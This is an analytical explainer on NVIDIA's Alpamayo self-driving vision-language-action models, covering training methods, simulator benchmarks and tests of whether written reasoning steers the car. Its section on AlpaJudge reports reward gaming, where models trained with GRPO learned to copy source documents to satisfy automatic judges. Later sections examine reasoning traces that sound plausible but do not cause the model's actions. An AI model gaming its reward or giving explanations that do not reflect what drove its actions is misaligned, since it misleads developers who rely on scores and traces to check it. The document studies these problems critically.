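*Alpamayo-R1* uses a method called flow matching. In training, a program mixes a recorded control value with random noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded value. If the human driver braked at −2 m/s² and the random number is 1, the direction is −2 − 1 = −3. When the model drives, it adds a tenth of the predicted direction in each of ten steps, so the value goes from 1 to 0.7, then 0.4, and finally −2. The real network does this for 128 numbers at once, and its predicted direction depends on the images and the trace.

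The language model is also trained to write paths itself, as 128 tokens, so that it learns about words and motion together. NVIDIA doesn't use those tokens on the road because writing them takes 222 milliseconds, while the decoder takes about 9.

### Chain of Causation labels

A recording shows what a driver did but not why, so someone has to write the reasons. NVIDIA found three common faults in earlier collections of driving explanations and designed its own labels, called *Chain of Causation*, to avoid them. The examples below are illustrative.

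| Fault | Example | Rule against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague advice | "Be careful near the van" | Name a decision from a fixed list |
| Irrelevant causes | "It is sunny and the road is wide" | Include only what influenced the decision |
| Knowledge of the future | "Slow down, because the parked car will pull out" | Use only evidence from before the decision |

The last fault arises when annotators watch the whole clip before they write. If the parked car has not yet shown any sign of moving, a model trained on this label learns to state causes it can't see.

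Labelling starts with choosing a moment, usually half a second before the driver changes behaviour. An annotator first watches only the two seconds before that moment and lists the relevant evidence, such as a stopped van and an empty oncoming lane. The annotator then watches the next six seconds and records what the driver did, choosing at most one of seven speed decisions and at most one of eight steering decisions. The annotator then writes a short trace that connects the decision to the evidence already listed. A second person checks every label, and auditors check 10 to 20% of them again.

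The full set of labels covers 700,000 video segments. People wrote or verified only about a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. The models follow similar steps to the human labellers, but they receive the future video and are told to take their evidence from the past. The human labelling tool separates past from future more strictly, so the automatic labels are more likely to reflect knowledge of the future.

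NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade labels by answering true-or-false questions about them. GPT-5 agreed with human graders 92% of the time. The structured labels scored 133% higher on cause and effect than free-form explanations. Some of that advantage could come from GPT-5 preferring its own kind of writing, although its agreement with human graders makes this less concerning.

Even an accurate label is an inference about the driver's reasons, because nobody asked the driver. If a driver slowed to look for a parking space just as a cyclist appeared, an annotator would probably give the cyclist as the reason. The labels teach a model to give plausible reasons for human driving, but whether those reasons affect the path the model plans is a separate question.

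Outside researchers can't fully reproduce the first model's training. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that NVIDIA released the model's weights but not the training recipe or the 80,000 hours of driving data. NVIDIA has since been more open. According to Leiphone, the public data for Alpamayo 2 Edge include about 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million Chain of Causation labels, which Alpamayo 2 Super generated. NVIDIA says 2 Super can also link its reasoning to regions of the camera image, which should make it easier to check whether a stated cause was visible.

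### Training in three stages

*Alpamayo-R1* starts from Cosmos-Reason, a VLM that NVIDIA had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers, many of them about physical scenes. It then goes through three stages:

1. The model learns to predict the human driver's path from recorded drives.
2. It learns to write a trace before the path, by imitating the Chain of Causation data.
3. Reinforcement learning scores its own traces and paths.

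After the second stage, the model still made mistakes that imitation doesn't directly correct. It sometimes described a construction site as normal traffic. At a stop sign, its reasoning trace correctly described stopping and then moving off, but its path stopped halfway and never resumed. During imitation, the model predicts each word after a correct beginning, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own errors. These errors can compound within a single output, as they do on a larger scale over a whole drive.

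The third stage gives each output a reward with three parts:

- **Reasoning quality.** A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, compares the trace with the label and gives it 0 to 5 points.
- **Agreement between reasoning and action.** A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". The output gets 1 if these match the trace and 0 if they don't.
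- **Path quality.** The output loses points for distance from the human path, collisions and jerky motion.

Each part misses some failures that the others help to detect. A trace can get the full reasoning score even when the path doesn't match it. A model that writes "keep speed, the road is clear" and drives into the van gets the full agreement score but does badly on the other two parts. Even with all three parts, a good reason that the annotator didn't think of may score poorly, because the reasoning score measures similarity to the label.

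### Group-relative policy optimisation

The algorithm that uses these rewards is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). It generates several outputs for the same scene and compares each reward with the group's average. The difference is the output's *advantage*:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose the model produces four outputs for the van scene. In this invented example, the reasoning score ranges from 0 to 1, and the reward is the sum of the three parts.

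| Trace and path | Reasoning | Agreement | Path | Reward | Advantage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nudge left around the van"; passes with room | 1.0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.8 | +0.9 | 0.50 |
| "Nudge left around the van"; goes straight on | 1.0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.10 |
| "Slow down for the van"; stops behind it | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | 1.2 | +0.3 | 0.27 |
| "Keep speed, road clear"; goes straight on | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.12 |

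The average reward is 3.6 ÷ 4 = 0.9. NVIDIA's version converts each advantage A into a weight by calculating e^A and dividing by the group's total. (A setting, equal to 1 here, controls how unequal the weights are.) Training then pushes up the probability of each output in proportion to its weight. Four equal outputs would each have a weight of 0.25. The first and third have higher weights than that, so on average they become more likely and the other two less likely. A penalty also limits how much the model can change from its state after imitation training.

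Because training compares outputs within a scene, the model can still learn from a difficult one. If all four rewards are low, the output with the highest reward still gets the largest weight. But if all four are equally low, the advantages are zero and the model doesn't learn which output to prefer.

NVIDIA tested combinations of rewards on its 0.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows the results on recorded scenes for the most likely of six outputs.

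| Training | Path error | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning raised the reasoning grade by 45%, but the model's paths matched its reasoning traces less often and were slightly further from the human driver's path. A higher reasoning grade is therefore poor evidence of better driving. Adding the agreement reward fixed both problems, and the safety reward reduced close encounters the most.

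The reasoning and agreement scores warrant some caution because the same kinds of grader supplied the training rewards. The scores show that training worked as intended, but not that an independent judge would see the same improvement.

### What the R1 results support

NVIDIA's main results for R1 come from three kinds of test. In the open-loop and simulated tests, NVIDIA compared R1 with a model trained on the same clips that wrote no reasoning.

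| Evidence | Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Path error over 6 seconds in hard scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Simulated | Drives that left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulated | Drives with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Simulated | Kilometres between events, at-fault score | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |
| Road | City driving in a test car | Not tested | No human intervention |

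The first row shows the "up to 12%" improvement in planning, which comes from the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The gain in more ordinary scenes was 4.8%. The error is measured on the best of six paths, but a car can follow only one. A third model, which named its manoeuvres before planning but gave no reasons, had an error of 0.928 metres in the hard scenes. About half of the improvement could therefore come from naming the manoeuvres rather than from giving reasons for them.

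The simulated results come from 75 difficult scenes in AlpaSim. The 35% reduction in off-road driving amounts to about five scenes, which is reasonably encouraging. The 25% reduction in close encounters amounts to about one scene, too few to show an improvement. The at-fault score, which ignores close encounters from behind, hardly changed. NVIDIA also excluded events more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the images become unreliable there. The results may therefore miss some serious failures.

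Changing how the model outputs its path made a larger difference. In a separate comparison, a model that used the flow-matching decoder travelled 1.27 kilometres between at-fault events, compared with 0.59 kilometres for one that wrote its path as tokens. The test conditions differed, but the output method may matter at least as much as whether the model explains the path.

The road test shows that R1 can control a real car in city traffic, but NVIDIA does not report how far the car drove, so nobody can calculate a failure rate.

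These figures don't apply to later versions. NVIDIA's model card for *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* repeats them beside a leftover note, "TODO: update the number when have 10B model". For Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA reports an open-loop error of 0.911 metres on 1,434 difficult samples. This is higher than R1's 0.868, but the samples and path length differ, so the higher error doesn't show that the larger model plans worse.

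### AlpaGym: learning from whole drives

R1's reinforcement learning gave the model no feedback on the results of its plans. AlpaGym, which NVIDIA introduced with 2 Super, supplies that feedback by training the model on whole drives in AlpaSim. NVIDIA says developers build the reward from AlpaSim's driving metrics.

Unlike DAgger, AlpaGym needs no expert to label the right action, only a score. But a 20-second drive can contain a hundred or more plans, and a single low score doesn't identify which one caused the crash.

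NVIDIA reports that this training improved the "closed-loop driving performance" of 2 Edge by 48.9%, but that phrase doesn't identify the metric. The baseline is the best version of the same model without closed-loop RL, not R1 or a competitor. Leiphone reports a result that may be related. In 875 AlpaSim scenes, each run three times, 2 Edge drove 15.15 kilometres per at-fault collision or departure from the road. If the 48.9% gain refers to this measure, the baseline would be about 10.2 kilometres (15.15 ÷ 1.489).

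Even then, the percentage would be uncertain. If each run lasted 20 seconds at an average of 30 km/h, all 2,625 runs would cover about 440 kilometres. That would mean about 43 events before closed-loop training and 29 after it. The improvement would probably be real, but a few events either way would noticeably change the percentage.

The result also comes from the model's home simulator, so testing 2 Edge in HUGSIM or Odyssey would better measure how well it drives in general.

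Distances between events are also hard to compare across Alpamayo models. DataNorth's *NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super for autonomous driving* gives 2 Super an AlpaSim score of 1.50 on 910 scenes. The small model's score is about ten times higher, but this doesn't mean it drives ten times better than 2 Super, its teacher, because the scenes differ and the events that count may differ too.

### AlpaJudge as examiner and teacher

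NVIDIA developed another model, AlpaJudge, to grade reasoning traces. According to Leiphone, it has two versions. One compares a trace with a reference explanation without receiving any images, so it can't detect when the reference is wrong. The other needs no reference and grades the trace using the front camera images and the car's past and future manoeuvres. Two of its five criteria, safety and whether the trace matches the car's action, make up 60% of the score. The other three are whether the scene supports the trace, whether the trace omits anything important, and whether the causes it gives make sense. Because this version uses future manoeuvres, it can grade recorded drives but can't supervise a car on the road.

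NVIDIA uses AlpaJudge to evaluate models, choose training examples and supply rewards. It favours training examples with middling scores, which made up 27% of the original data and 81% of the selection. Very low scores are harder to use because they can mean either a difficult scene or a bad label.

Using the same judge for both rewards and evaluation is risky. Suppose the judge slightly overrates reasoning traces that mention the vehicle ahead. RL will train the model to mention it more often, and the evaluation score will rise whether or not the reasoning has improved.

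An experiment on 2 Super shows how far a score and human opinion can diverge:

| Reward used in training | Change in automatic score | Change in human rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlpaJudge | +10.2% | +11.4% |
| Baseline reward | +13.4% | +1.8% |

A developer who looked only at the automatic score would have picked the baseline reward, even though people saw almost no improvement from it. This is good evidence for AlpaJudge, whose developers calibrated it against human ratings, but it doesn't show that the calibration would hold during much longer training.

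Work on text generators gives a more extreme example. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) used GRPO to train models that answer questions from supplied documents. The rewards were simple proxies for the criteria that automatic judges use to check whether the documents support an answer. The models learned to copy the documents, and their average accuracy on a set of medical questions fell from 0.51 to 0.21, although such a judge would rate the copied text as highly faithful. Penalizing badly formatted answers, a common remedy for such gaming, made the copying worse.

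Developers of driving models have some protection against this. NVIDIA combines the AlpaJudge reward with measures of path error and comfort, so a model can't succeed on its reasoning traces alone. Human ratings, or a judge not used in training, would be a better final test of the traces, and closed-loop results are a better test of the driving.

### Qwen-Drive-1.0: reinforcement learning for the planner only

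*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), from the Qwen Team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a model with a similar structure but a different use of RL. Its backbone is a general VLM with 4 billion parameters, and a separate planner with 1.1 billion turns the backbone's internal values into a five-second path. Training has four stages:

1. An added perception module learns to locate objects, occupied space and road markings in three dimensions, while the backbone stays fixed.
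2. The perception module and the backbone train together on these tasks and on questions about images.
3. The planner learns to imitate recorded paths, sometimes with a written reason as extra input.
4. RL improves the planner, using rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and matching human preferences.

The backbone stays fixed in the last two stages, which helps it keep its general abilities. The developers want this because the same model could also run the car's voice assistant. They added reinforcement learning because imitation learning penalises good paths that differ from the recorded one.

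The fourth stage cut the off-road rate in closed-loop simulation from 24% to 12%. Since RL changed only the planner, better reasoning in the backbone can't explain the improvement. This suggests that rewarding good paths can bring large gains without any reward for explanations, though it doesn't show that reasoning is useless. R1's reduction from 17% to 11% came from adding reasoning data, so the sizes of the two reductions are not comparable.

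### Deadlines

A model that reasons well can still act too late. R1's developers aimed for about 100 milliseconds per cycle and measured 99 milliseconds on a powerful workstation graphics card. Without the reasoning trace, the cycle took 29 milliseconds.

Version 1.5 is far slower. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, measured 717 milliseconds per cycle on a similar card, with 38% of that time going to a trace of only about 16 tokens. The model is larger, and their setup used four cameras instead of the two in R1's experiments. They then cut the time to 151 milliseconds in several ways:

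- The program keeps its results for earlier frames, because three quarters of the images in each cycle are ones the model has already processed.
- A small network drafts several words of the trace at once, and the main model checks them.
- The decoder reuses earlier results for four of its eight steps.
- The language model stores and processes its numbers at lower precision.

The error of the best of six paths rose by about 0.08 metres. Li and colleagues consider this negligible, but it may not be, since adding reasoning to R1 reduced the error by only 0.13 metres in hard scenes. However, collision and off-road rates fell in their simulations, which matters more.

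For 2 Edge, an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page gives 160 to 190 milliseconds from image to path on DRIVE AGX Thor, a computer built for cars. A car travels this far in that time:

| Speed | In 160 ms | In 190 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 2.2 m | 2.6 m |
| 120 km/h | 5.3 m | 6.3 m |

During this time, the car keeps following its previous plan. The delay matters most when something unexpected happens. If a child steps out from behind the van just after the cameras have taken their images, the car may have to finish one cycle before it starts computing a plan that accounts for the child. Two cycles of 190 milliseconds take 380 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.3 metres. A human driver who takes a second to react would travel 14 metres at the same speed.

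To save time, 2 Edge generates a full trace only for scenes it classifies as needing one. On a quiet road, it outputs a single special marker instead. The cameras, vision encoder and action expert work as usual, so the car still gets a new path.

This reduces the average amount of computation but doesn't help much with the worst case. The model writes its longest traces in complicated scenes, where a late plan is often most dangerous, so developers need to check that those cycles meet the deadline. They also need to check how well the model chooses when to reason, because if it fails to detect the child, it may treat the scene as routine and skip the reasoning that could have helped.

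## The AlpaSim challenge: what written reasoning adds to driving

Alpamayo-R1 spends most of its response time writing a reasoning trace, which is worthwhile only if the trace makes the car drive better. Arguments about this often mix three claims:

- Training on reasoning data produces a better driver.
- Writing out the reasoning while driving makes it better still.
- Reasoning helps mostly in rare situations, which barely affect an average score.

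Any one of these could be true without the others. Much of the evidence comes from AlpaSim, the NVIDIA simulator used in the turning tests. Developers competed on it in a public challenge in 2026.

### Rules and results

NVIDIA ran the *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) with the research group KE:SAI and the University of Hong Kong. The larger of its two tracks, PAI-AV, used scenes from nine countries, and the smaller one used nuPlan recordings. Teams submitted their software, and the organisers ran it on hidden scenes. Each team had three official attempts a month. Teams could use only public data and models to win a nuPlan prize, but PAI-AV entrants could also use private ones.

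The organisers scored each scene largely by AlpaSim's usual rule, with zero for any serious failure, but ranked teams by a *capability score* instead of their average score. The capability score comes from item response theory, a method used in educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate.

Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) report in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* that their system won the nuPlan track with a capability score of 2573. Another version had a higher average score (97.6 out of 100, against 96.9) but a lower capability score, 2535. The 95% intervals for the capability scores are about 300 points wide, so they give little evidence that either version is better. Gao and colleagues came third in the PAI-AV track with 2497, using the openpilot-based policy described earlier.

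Neither entry writes any reasoning. The nuPlan winner adds a few rules to a small, unmodified KE:SAI model. For example, one rule keeps a stationary car waiting until the vehicle ahead has moved away, and another replaces any plan that leaves the predicted road. The rules raised the average score from 92.1 to 96.9 and the distance between at-fault incidents from 0.83 to 1.77 kilometres.

### KE:SAI's small model

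In November 2026 KE:SAI released a new version of its driving model, called "garage" in the turning tests. It has 68 million parameters, about 1/150 as many as Alpamayo 1.5, and uses only a front camera and no language. It was trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings in less than a day on eight graphics processors. KE:SAI reports that it scored higher in AlpaSim than both Alpamayo 1, the released version of R1, and Alpamayo 1.5.

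The model receives the current camera image, another from one second earlier and the car's speed. It can also receive target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route. Speed and target points are useful, but they can encourage *shortcut learning*, in which a model gets a low training error by relying on a cue that fails when the model is used.

A model given target points can learn the shortcut of steering straight at them without interpreting the image, and will then follow a point even when it lies off the road. If the model is also given the car's current speed, it can learn to copy that speed, because cars in recordings mostly continue at about the same speed. Researchers call this the copycat problem, and it makes the model brake too late when a van ahead slows down.

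KE:SAI trains the model in three stages so that it learns to use its camera before it gets either cue:

1. In pretraining, the network learns to map the road and locate objects from images, without speed or target points.
2. In midtraining, it gets a planner and the car's speed, and learns to drive without target points.
3. In post-training, the planner gets target points while the image-processing part of the network stays fixed.

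Even in the last stage, the training program hides each target point with probability 0.91. All three are hidden in about 75% of the examples (0.91³), so the model still has to drive from its images. The points mainly help it choose which way to go at a fork. With the same amount of compute, introducing the points later worked better than giving them to the planner from the start.

### The effect of AlpaSim training data

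About 7 of the 1,800 hours (0.4%) came from AlpaSim's own training scenes, but a few hours can be enough to adapt a model to a simulator. In *ARGUS*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) first trained a driving model over 5 million hours of driving in a simple simulated world drawn in flat colours, then used 2.2 hours of AlpaSim images to teach it to drive from camera images. It beat a planner trained on 1,800 hours of driving, which was very probably KE:SAI's.

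KE:SAI's model therefore probably had some advantage on AlpaSim, as did Alpamayo 1.5. In the turning tests, KE:SAI's model passed more turns than Alpamayo 1.5 on HUGSIM and Odyssey, where neither had this advantage, but fewer on AlpaSim. Its AlpaSim training is therefore unlikely to explain all of its success.

The size of its lead is uncertain. Gao and colleagues measured its score as 77.4 out of 100 on 433 public scenes, while the organisers' reference runs on a public set of 441 scenes gave Alpamayo-R1 55.0. But Gao and colleagues may have tested a different version, because they describe their copy as trained in closed loop, whereas KE:SAI reports using only imitation.

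The result shows that a model can score well in AlpaSim without language or billions of parameters. But the two models also differ in their data, cameras and planners, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

### AXE: choosing from 8,192 paths

*AXE*, an entry from the Korean university KAIST, is also a small model without language. Its planner chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 possible paths (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The model predicts each path's collision risk, road position and progress. It ranks last any path that seems to hit something or leave the road, then picks the best of the rest.

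The model has 48.3 million parameters and first learned by imitation. The team then used reinforcement learning in AlpaSim to train about half a million added parameters over roughly 31,000 drives. The team used language only to prepare the data. A VLM described recorded scenes to help the team find scenes similar to those the planner had failed.

Lim and colleagues name several likely failures. The car can't make a tight U-turn if no suitable path is on the list, and it has fewer suitable paths in rare situations. The filter can miss a vehicle that the model fails to detect. The training labels don't include traffic lights, so the car may run a red light. The team reports no challenge score, so it is unclear how much the reinforcement learning helped.

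### GatedVLA: a large model with an emergency brake

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) started with Qwen-Drive's four-billion-parameter VLM and trained a new action expert to plan 2.5 seconds ahead. The resulting model is a VLA, but it writes no reasoning, and its only text input is the fixed instruction "predict trajectory".

A separate program can slow the car. It detects road users in the front-camera image, estimates the gap to the nearest one on the planned path, and calculates the braking needed:

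required braking = closing speed² ÷ (2 × usable distance)

The usable distance is the gap minus both a 2.5-metre margin and the distance the car closes in 0.4 seconds. If the car is closing at 10 m/s on a van 30 metres ahead, the usable distance is 30 − 2.5 − 4 = 23.5 metres and the required braking is about 2.1 m/s². If the van is 20 metres ahead, the required braking is 3.7 m/s², which exceeds the limit of 3, so the program brakes.

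On 150 public scenes, the brake raised the average score from 51.7 to 59.9 and cut scenes with at-fault collisions from 34 to 11. The gain may be smaller on new scenes, because the team tuned the brake on these. In one set of runs, the brake also increased the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, from 15 to 25.

With the brake, most of the score still lost came from leaving the road or the route, which braking can't prevent. The brake also missed some obstacles about two metres to the side or reacted to them late. Without the brake, the final plan didn't include slowing down in 64% of front collisions, and Hiratsuka and colleagues suspect that the model was copying its own motion.

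Simple speed rules also made a large difference to the third-placed PAI-AV entry. When Gao and colleagues removed the rule that limits speed behind another vehicle, the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision rose from 15 to 76 out of 433, and the score fell by 15 points.

The table puts several of these models together. The scene sets are similar but not identical, so small differences mean little.

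| Model | Writes reasoning | Closest training data to the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' policy | No | Its own drives in AlpaSim | 90.7 |
| KE:SAI's model | No | AlpaSim training scenes | 77.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Yes | NVIDIA recordings | 55.0 |
| GatedVLA without the brake | No | NVIDIA recordings | 51.7 |
| DrivoR | No | Other recordings | 34.9 |

The scores correlate much more strongly with how closely the training data resembled the test than with whether the model writes reasoning. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers have to compare versions of the same model.

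### Does reasoning data produce a better driver?

R1 left the road less often than a version trained without reasoning, but it drove no farther between at-fault events. This comparison can't separate the effect of training on reasoning data from the effect of writing a reasoning trace while driving.

Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, separated the effect of learning to write reasoning from the effect of using the text to plan. They trained three versions of one 3.9-billion-parameter model on the same 3.8 million driving events. The first had no reasoning labels. The second learned to write reasoning, which its action expert used to plan. The third, TacitVLA, also learned to write reasoning, but its action expert could never access the text. TacitVLA can therefore drive without writing its reasoning and still benefit from whatever the rest of the network learned from the labels.

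All three drove the 441 public AlpaSim scenes three times. The figures after ± are standard deviations over those runs.

| Reasoning | Score | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Kilometres between these events | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 ± 2.2 | 6.9% | 9.5% | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 127 ms |
| In training only | 52.5 ± 0.3 | 6.7% | 10.0% | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 127 ms |
| In training and while driving | 52.3 ± 1.4 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 269 ms |

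Both versions trained on reasoning scored about six points higher than the one trained without it. This is good evidence that reasoning data can improve training, although Lu and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the gap could be chance. TacitVLA drove no further between collisions and road departures than the model without reasoning, so its extra points probably came mainly from following the route better or making more progress, rather than from driving more safely.

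However, NoRD, a driving VLA trained without reasoning data, is competitive with models trained with such data, so the data are not essential. This makes the cost of collecting reasoning labels harder to justify, but the result doesn't show whether NoRD would have driven better with them.

### Does writing the reasoning on the road help?

In the same experiment, writing the reasoning while driving more than doubled the response time and left the score unchanged. The model that wrote its reasoning had slightly fewer at-fault collisions than TacitVLA, but the difference was only about five scenes in 441. The experiment included only one trained model of each kind, so this is at most weak evidence of a safety benefit.

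Written text clearly helped when it served as memory. In a robot task that required counting button presses, the model without reasoning succeeded 8% of the time. Both reasoning versions kept a written list of completed steps and succeeded about 74% of the time. TacitVLA wrote each entry while the robot was moving, so the writing caused no delay. The driving models kept no such list and used each trace only for the current plan.

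Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, varied how strongly the reasoning affected Alpamayo 1.5. At each step, the action expert predicts how to change the path, once with the trace and once without it. Their program combines the two predictions:

change used = change without trace + weight × (change with trace − change without trace)

If the predicted changes are −1 without the trace and −3 with it, a weight of 0.5 gives −2. A weight of 0 removes the trace's influence, and a weight of 1 gives the original model's prediction. Seo and Joa also trained a small controller to choose the weight at each step.

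| Weight | Path error (lower is better) | Scenes passed, of 300 | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 0.98 | 262 | 7 |

The open-loop path error was slightly lower with the trace removed than at full weight, but in closed loop the car passed nine fewer scenes without the trace. The car drove each scene only once per setting. If the two sets of results were independent, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 18 scenes.

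Removing the trace may also understate how well a model can drive without one. Alpamayo 1.5 learned to plan with a trace, so removing it puts the action expert in a situation it wasn't trained for. TacitVLA's action expert learned to plan without a trace, so that experiment is a fairer test of whether a car needs to write out its reasoning while driving.

The adaptive-weight result is more encouraging for written reasoning because it suggests that traces help in some scenes and mislead in others. In one scene, the trace included an impossible lane change, and the original model followed it and left the recorded path. But the controller learned its choices in AlpaSim, and its gain over the original model was only ten scenes.

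### Does reasoning help in rare situations?

An average score could easily miss a large benefit in rare situations. If 1% of scenes contain something unusual, such as a police officer directing traffic, and reasoning raises the pass rate in those scenes from 50% to 80%, the overall pass rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points. A few hundred scenes are too few to detect that difference.

Some results fit this idea. R1's reasoning reduced its path error more in hard scenes than in ordinary ones. Seo and Joa also tested Alpamayo 1.5 on recorded scenes that Waymo had chosen for being unusual. The score in this test is based on human ratings of possible paths. The model scored 8.14 with a weight of 0.25 on the reasoning, and about 8.24 with weights of both 0.75 and 1. But in the AlpaSim recordings, a weight of 0.5 was clearly better than 1. Reasoning may therefore deserve more weight in unusual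 scenes, but the two tests use different scores, and both use recordings, so the model never controls the car.

Robot tests suggest that any such benefit could come from using reasoning only in training. Lu and colleagues found no gain from reasoning on a standard set of tasks, where every version succeeded about 98% of the time. Under changed conditions, such as a different starting position for the robot, the success rate was 67.6% without reasoning, 73.5% with written reasoning and 72.9% with reasoning only in training.

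NVIDIA also runs the *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026), in which models reason in words about rare scenes, including roadworks and emergencies. A good explanation would not show that writing it made the model drive better through roadworks. To test that, a developer would need to run versions with and without written reasoning through many rare scenes in closed loop, with each version trained for the way it is used.

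## VLADriveBench: does the stated reasoning steer the car?

A reasoning trace that doesn't raise a driving score could still be useful as an explanation. After a collision, an engineer who finds the trace "keep speed, the lane is clear" might conclude that the model failed to detect a pedestrian. That conclusion is sound only if the trace influenced the car's path. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the action, and merely *plausible* if it sounds convincing without reflecting that process.

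### Correct, matching and causal

A trace can have any of three properties, and each needs its own test.

| Property | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Compare the trace with the scene | "The road is clear", with a van ahead |
| Matches the action | Compare the trace with the path | "Slow down for the van", but the car keeps its speed |
| Causes the action | Change the trace and nothing else | The path stays the same whatever the trace |

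A reasoning trace can match the car's action without causing it. Suppose a network detects a stopped van, and this detection separately affects the text and the path. Across many scenes, the model writes "slow down for the van" and the car slows down. If a researcher replaces the text with "speed up, the road is clear" and the car still slows down, the text was not the cause.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked the first two properties by hand for 150 traces from Alpamayo 1.5. They judged 100 of them reliable, meaning true to the scene, safe to follow and logically coherent. Of the other 50, 43 contained something that the camera images didn't support. 40 of the 52 traces about following another vehicle were reliable, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes were.

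Of the 100 reliable traces, 74 matched the path. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching ones, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign. The scenes were chosen for variety and one person labelled most of them, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary driving.

Judging whether a path matches its trace takes some care, because the road may curve. In one case the trace was "nudge left" to avoid a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Relative to its lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, so the path did match the trace.

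### What VLADriveBench measures

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) tested whether reasoning traces are correct, whether they match the model's actions and whether they cause those actions. It studied Alpamayo R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION, a VLA that, before it plans, answers three questions in words about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision.

The tests ran in CARLA. Each scene had exactly one critical object (a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign) and no other traffic, so it was clear what a good trace should mention. Three language models labelled the traces by majority vote, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with a person's on a sample of 200.

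*Mention* is how often the trace includes the critical object, and *hallucination* is how often it includes something that isn't there. VLADriveBench also checks for *contradictions* within a trace, such as describing the road as clear in one answer and blocked by a car in the next.

To check whether the words match the action, a program converts each into a set of plausible speed changes and tests whether the two sets overlap. For example, "maintain speed" at 6 m/s allows "maintain" or "accelerate". If the plan sets a target speed of 5.7 m/s, a drop of 5%, the program classifies it as "maintain" or "decelerate". Both sets contain "maintain", so they match. A target of 5 m/s, a drop of 17%, is classified only as "decelerate", so it does not match. The program averages the results over each metre of road so that ten seconds at a red light don't outweigh the rest of the drive.

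The table gives results for objects 10 to 20 metres away, except for the contradiction results, which cover whole traces. The last row is an unweighted average over seven kinds of scene.

| Measure | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a pedestrian in the car's lane | 25% | 75% | 76% |
| Hallucinates in the same scenes | 60% | 20% | 18% |
| Contradicts itself | 14% | Under 0.2% | Under 0.2% |
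| Words match the action | 87% | 76% | 67% |

ORION's reasoning traces were the least accurate but matched its actions best overall. Alpamayo 1.5 did better than ORION on pedestrians in the lane and on stop signs, but its traces matched its actions only 13% of the time as it approached a car blocking the lane. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the Alpamayo models slow down early and then creep forward while their traces still call for slowing down.

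Part of the difference may come from the measure. Between 2 and 4 m/s, the program classed all but one of 4,542 results from the two Alpamayo models as "maintain", regardless of the trace. Alpamayo also used a different controller from ORION, so the target speeds may not be comparable.

### Replacing the reasoning

To test causation, the team replaced each model's reasoning with other text and kept the images, the car's motion and the random numbers the same. Alpamayo's action expert then received the same internal values as if the model had written the new text itself. In ORION, the new text replaced the answers to the three questions.

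The replacement procedure itself could change the planned path, even if the wording didn't matter. To test for this, the researchers removed each model's own text and put it back using the same procedure. Alpamayo's planned paths did not change, and ORION's changed by less than 2 millimetres, so any larger change must come from the new text.

VLADriveBench tested ORION on an empty city street and measured how far the model planned to travel in the next three seconds. One replacement text was a trace that ORION had written when it braked.

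| Replacement text | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| ORION's own text, put back | 0.00 m |
| Text from the moment when it braked | −0.43 m |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| "Depicts" 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m |
| A false warning of a pedestrian | +0.19 m |
| A false warning of a red light | +0.22 m |

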